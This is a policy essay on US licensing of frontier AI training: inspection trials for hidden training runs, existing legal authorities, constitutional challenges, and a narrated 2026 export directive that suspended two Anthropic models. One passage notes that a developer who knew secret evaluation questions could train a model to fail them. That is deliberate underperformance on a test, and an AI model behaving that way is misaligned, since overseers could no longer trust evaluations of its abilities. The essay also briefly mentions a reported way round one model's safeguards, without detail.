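A government can't learn how well the whole system works from separate experiments on a chip, a transcript or a cable. The best test would be a trial in a working data centre, with thousands of chips and ordinary customers, in which the inspectors don't know beforehand whether any unauthorised training took place.

An independent team would choose periods at random in which to carry out an undeclared training run. The team could study the inspectors' methods and adapt the run to them, whereas the hidden training in Kimpson's experiment was not adapted in this way. After each period, the inspectors would say whether they thought a run had taken place. The organisers would publish how many runs the inspectors caught, how many false alarms they raised, what the inspections cost and whether any of the data centre's secrets leaked.

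The trial would last just over a year if each test period took a week. If the inspectors caught all 29 hidden runs in 29 periods, the organisers could say with 95 per cent confidence that the true detection rate was at least 90 per cent, the level Shavit aimed for. They would need another 29 periods with no hidden runs and no false alarms to show that the false-alarm rate was below 10 per cent. A 10 per cent false-alarm rate would still mean about five unfounded accusations a year against a data centre that followed the rules, so a regulator would probably want a longer trial or a second stage of investigation before accusing anyone.

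The search for undeclared sites needs a separate trial. A government could leave some of its registered data centres off the list it gives to inspectors, then count how many of them the inspectors find and how many unrelated buildings they ask to enter. The omitted sites would already be running, so the main expense would be the inspectors' time.

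## What the law allows, and who restrains the licensing authority

A regulator needs legal authority to refuse a training run or send inspectors into a data centre. No US statute requires a licence to train an AI model. A president who wanted to impose one would need a new law from Congress or would have to stretch existing laws written for arms factories, exports and foreign emergencies.

LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum written while Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in force, examines eleven groups of existing US legal authorities. It concludes that they couldn't support a full licensing system, although some could support parts of one.

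### What a president can do without Congress

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, offers the most legal authority. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies, and Biden apparently relied on it to make developers report their training runs. Critics said the act was meant to support production, not to restrict companies. LawAI finds this unconvincing as an objection to a reporting requirement, but notes that earlier administrations had mostly used the section for one-off industry surveys, whereas Biden's requirement had no end date.

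Title I of the act comes closer to a licence. It lets the president make companies put certain contracts first, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks necessary for national defence. LawAI describes two ways to use these powers against a developer. The Commerce Department could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or it could order a company that failed them to work on something else first. Under the first method, Larkfield, the invented developer, would need the department's approval to get its 97,500 chips. However, no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used the act to speed up production of masks and ventilators rather than to stop it. Congress's 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025, so any later use depends on a further renewal.

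Section 708 gives competitors a defence against antitrust suits over a voluntary agreement between them if the president approves it. The leading developers could use this to agree on safety standards, or on how fast to increase the size of their training runs. The agreement would not bind companies that didn't sign it.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends a controlled item abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company, with immediate effect, by sending it an "is informed" letter. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". A company that trains a model in Virginia with an entirely American staff exports nothing, so the act doesn't cover its training run. But if a company employs foreign engineers, a licence requirement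 for training code or partly trained weights could disrupt its run by cutting off their access. Software that anyone can download is generally exempt, so the act is a poor tool for preventing open release.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president regulate or prohibit transactions involving a foreign country or national after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Biden used it for the proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers. LawAI suggests that a president could also use it to make American developers pass a safety evaluation before selling access to their models abroad. The act wouldn't cover an American company that rents American chips to train a model for American customers. It also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights qualify.

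LawAI considers several other laws, most of them less suitable:

| Law | How a president or agency might use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Federal procurement law | Require government contractors to follow safety rules when they train models | A company can give up the contracts |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Sue developers over careless practices and settle for audits or deletion of a model | Works case by case, and exists to protect consumers |
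| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close or seize data centres in a national emergency | No president has used it, and it was meant for radio equipment |
| Atomic Energy Act | Require a permit for models likely to produce secret nuclear-weapons data | Hard to prove in advance, and may violate free speech |
| Biological weapons law | Ask a court to block a model that would help to make such weapons | Applies only to "knowing" assistance |

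Courts would probably be suspicious of a training licence based on any of these. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and deciding who may build frontier AI would surely be one. The critics' point about production is also much stronger against a licence than it was against the reports Biden required, because Congress has never clearly said that the Defense Production Act lets a president forbid a company to train a model. Without a new statute, developers could probably get a licensing regime overturned quickly in court.

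### Is training a model speech?

Even a statute would have to satisfy the Constitution. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark warns that legal challenges could invalidate restrictions on AI development and advises lawmakers to consider such challenges ahead of time.

A developer could challenge a requirement to get a training licence on free-speech grounds. LawAI recounts that in the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because they were prior restraints, which require people to get the government's permission before speaking. The developer could argue that model weights are also code, and that requiring a licence to train a model amounts to requiring permission to write.

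LawAI replies that weights are purely functional. Programmers can learn from reading source code, but nobody can read a trillion weights. A training licence also restricts what a company does with its chips and leaves it free to publish its research. The developer might answer that a burden on the means of producing speech can also be unconstitutional, since the Supreme Court once struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. But that tax singled out the press, whereas a compute threshold applies equally to drug-design models and chatbots.

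The objection becomes much stronger if the regulator judges a model by its opinions. Refusing a training run because the developer's last chatbot criticised the president would be censorship, but a regulator with wide discretion could disguise it as a safety decision by claiming that the new model might help somebody make a pathogen.

A court might still uphold a licence that it treated as a restraint on speech. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court said that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time and bear the burden of justifying a ban, and that a court must rule promptly. A training law with deadlines and quick judicial review would be easier to defend.

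### Searches of data centres

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Customers have little claim to privacy in the chip-hours and job lengths that a compute provider already records, and Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, thinks a government can demand these figures. She argues, however, that a customer who encrypts its data and keeps the key has a reasonable expectation of privacy in the contents. Courts haven't settled the point, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that encryption cannot create such an expectation.

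The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a provider may, for its own reasons, search its service for abuse. A provider becomes the government's agent if it searches mainly to help the authorities. Most of the case law concerns images of child abuse. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that Google was not acting for the government when it scanned users' files, because the law required it to report what it found but not to search. The rule proposed for cloud providers in 2024 likewise didn't require them to search, since it covered only training runs they knew about. A law that ordered them to search encrypted jobs for unlicensed training would be much easier to challenge.

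Lu adds that forcing a provider to write decryption software is probably compelled speech. Apple fought a similar demand in 2016, when the FBI wanted its help to open a dead attacker's iPhone. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) point out in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* that the question stayed open because the FBI got into the phone another way before the court hearing. They would let on-chip checks collect only limited facts, such as snapshots of the weights or whether a run has passed a threshold, and not the training data. But the weights are often a developer's most valuable secret, so Shavit's scheme, which leaves the snapshots with the owner, would be easier to defend.

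A separate line of cases governs in-person inspections. The Supreme Court allows routine inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, including mining and gun dealing. In 2015 it refused to add hotels to the list, and held that a hotel must have the chance to contest a police demand for its guest register before a neutral decision-maker. Congress could require licence holders to accept inspections and provide a quick hearing for those who object.

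### Property and delegated power

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Suppose Larkfield had bought its 97,500 chips, at $40,000 each, instead of renting them. If the regulator refused the licence, Larkfield would have $3.9 billion of hardware that it couldn't use for the planned run. It could still use the chips to serve customers or rent them out, and owners who can profit from their property in other ways rarely win compensation. Courts also consider what an investor could reasonably expect, so a company that bought its chips before the law existed would have a better claim. An order to surrender the chips or delete a finished model would raise a more serious question of compensation.

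Challengers could also argue that Congress had handed too much of its power to an agency. Congress has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the Supreme Court hasn't struck down a law for lacking one since the 1930s, and in 2025 it upheld another broad delegation. A change in 2024 poses a more practical problem, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. If the statute defined a frontier model by 10^26 FLOP and developers then found ways to do as much with a tenth of the compute, the agency couldn't count on a court to let it stretch the definition to cover the new models. Congress would have to explicitly let the agency revise the threshold.

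Some states are instead limiting their own power to regulate computing. Montana's "right to compute" law allows the state government to restrict the use of computers only for a compelling reason and in a narrowly tailored way. A federal licensing statute would override it.

### Ten days in June

The US government tested the limits of its existing powers in June 2026, over the release of models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of their hacking ability. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing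 it with other trusted partners. Developers could also help choose those partners.

The order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models. This is narrower than a promise not to require one, because it does not affect the government's powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those other laws. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals, including those it employed, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless it obtained a licence. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The department reportedly backed the order with a threat of criminal charges (PYMNTS, *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI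 Models*). Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide.

Anthropic and the US government disagree about the reason for the government's directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration of the reported way round Fable 5's safeguards, which turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that the company says other public models could also find. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Each side had an interest in its own version, and outsiders could not tell who was right without a published test.

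The letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to an article on Mondaq by the law firm Mayer Brown. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual grounds for concern. But it says that nobody had previously used the export rule to demand a licence for every foreigner in the world, and that the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology.

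The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. The department's earlier advice on remote access suggested that such use is not an export, and its November rule on renting chips raises a similar doubt.

In a letter of 18 June from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and the public, as required, before identifying the models as an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, later told a House committee that no other agency had done a review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

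### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June the department exempted a list of trusted partners, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but the letter didn't explain what that meant.

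OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for this and called it a short-term step. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress, which cites Axios. The think tank regards the Anthropic directive as an implicit threat behind the request. That is plausible, but OpenAI's statement mentions only its "ongoing engagement" with the government.

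The department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, as it confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed. Other developers therefore learned that the government could shut down a model within hours, but not how to avoid this.

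One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the directive, partly on the grounds that the department had exceeded its powers. Export decisions are hard to challenge because the 2018 act exempts them from most of the statute under which courts normally review agencies. The withdrawal also let the government argue that the court had nothing left to decide. The episode does not prove that the directive was lawful.

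The directive governed release and access. It didn't forbid Anthropic from training another model of any size, and the request to OpenAI concerned a model that already existed. The episode is still useful evidence about a training licence, because it shows that companies negotiate in private when an official can stop them without published criteria. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that a licensing regime might be necessary, but that this one was arbitrary and came too late, after customers had begun to depend on the model. In the directive's favour, it let officials act quickly against what they believed was an urgent danger. A training licence would need a similar emergency power, but with rules for what happens after it is used.

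### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that have read it are the big ones, that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that groups from the left and right want it published. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers among the things that the public didn't know. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two aren't independent.)

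The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that a voluntary review will miss some of the models it is meant to catch if major developers decline to take part or the government defines covered models too narrowly.

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September is also voluntary, but it does cover training. The companies promised to monitor their models both during training and after release. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. These deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has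 done what it promised, but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. A government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early February, 120 days after Trump announced the task force.

### Favouritism and delay

A licensing authority can favour a company without rejecting any applications. It could approve one developer's training run in a month and leave a rival's application unanswered for a year, by which time the rival's plan would be out of date.

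Published criteria make such treatment visible, because outsiders can check the two decisions against the same rules. A deadline limits the delay, but the law has to specify what happens when the authority misses it. If silence counts as approval, an understaffed authority will let dangerous runs through, and if it counts as refusal, the authority can still block an applicant by not deciding. Congress could instead require that overdue applications go to a judge, who would order the authority to decide within, say, two weeks.

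The criteria can't be fully public. A developer who knew the exact test questions could train a model to fail them, and the details of a biological test might help a terrorist. The authority could publish the abilities it tests for, the results that would lead it to refuse a license, and the procedure, but keep the questions secret.

### Capture by incumbents

The leading companies have a reason to support strict standards modelled on their own practices, because newcomers would find those standards harder to meet. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for such a "moat". The private preview of the review framework raises the same worry, since the companies consulted had an early say in rules that competitors couldn't read.

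The main safeguard is technical staff who can judge an application without relying on the applicant. They are hard to hire because AI companies pay far more than the government. LawAI notes that section 703 of the Defense Production Act lets agency heads recruit outside the normal civil service system and pay higher salaries. However, staff hired this way may have less job protection, and a regulator needs people who can safely tell their superiors that an application is dangerous. A waiting period before staff may join a licence holder would help keep them independent, but it would make recruitment even harder. The authority should also publish draft standards and take comments from universities, small companies and open-source developers.

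### Political pressure

Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department when the June directive arrived. Transformer found it hard to tell whether safety or dislike of the company motivated the decision. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, gives the hypothetical example of a president who blocks one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family has invested in. It concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos.

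Written reasons would make a political decision harder to disguise. If the authority has to state, when it decides, what danger it found and on what evidence, it can't easily invent a better explanation later for a judge. The authority could still give reasons when the evidence is secret, since judges can examine classified documents in private. The company would get the full reasons where security allowed, and the public would get a shorter version.

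A developer that will need another licence next year has good reason not to sue the authority that grants it, which makes a right of appeal less useful. The law should therefore also let affected customers and competitors appeal. The court also needs a deadline, because an ordinary lawsuit can outlast the useful life of a model. The FRONTIER Act's combination of written findings, orders that expire and a quick hearing would be a reasonable starting point for a training licence.

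Making the authority independent of the president is harder. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress couldn't protect the single director of a powerful agency from dismissal, so a president could probably replace the head of a licensing department who disobeyed. Publishing the technical staff's assessment alongside each decision would at least show when the head had overruled it.

### Power in the hands of licence holders

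Even a fair authority might license only three or four companies, which would have abilities that nobody else could legally develop. A government that depended on these companies for cyber defence would find it hard to punish them. The companies might also choose who gets early access to their systems. The Center for American Progress worries that one political party could become a trusted partner before an election while the other did not.

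Licences should expire, so that holders must show again that they meet the current standard. Every applicant that meets the standard should get a licence, because a quota would turn it into a valuable privilege. If early access gives a large advantage, the authority could require holders to publish which partners get it and why they were chosen. Antitrust law would still apply unless Congress or an approved voluntary agreement created an exemption.

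The authority's powers could also expire unless Congress renewed them. This can be a weak check, since Congress has repeatedly re-enacted the Defense Production Act and widened the definition of "national defense" on which the Act's powers depend. A renewal date works better if the authority must first publish how many training runs it refused or delayed, what it found in them, and how often a court overturned its decisions.

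The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to be able to override a president's restrictions on a model. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision just by voting to do so. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. Congress could avoid this problem by making every emergency restriction lapse after a fixed period unless it voted to extend it. The president would then need Congress's support to keep a model shut down, and the company could continue if Congress were divided.
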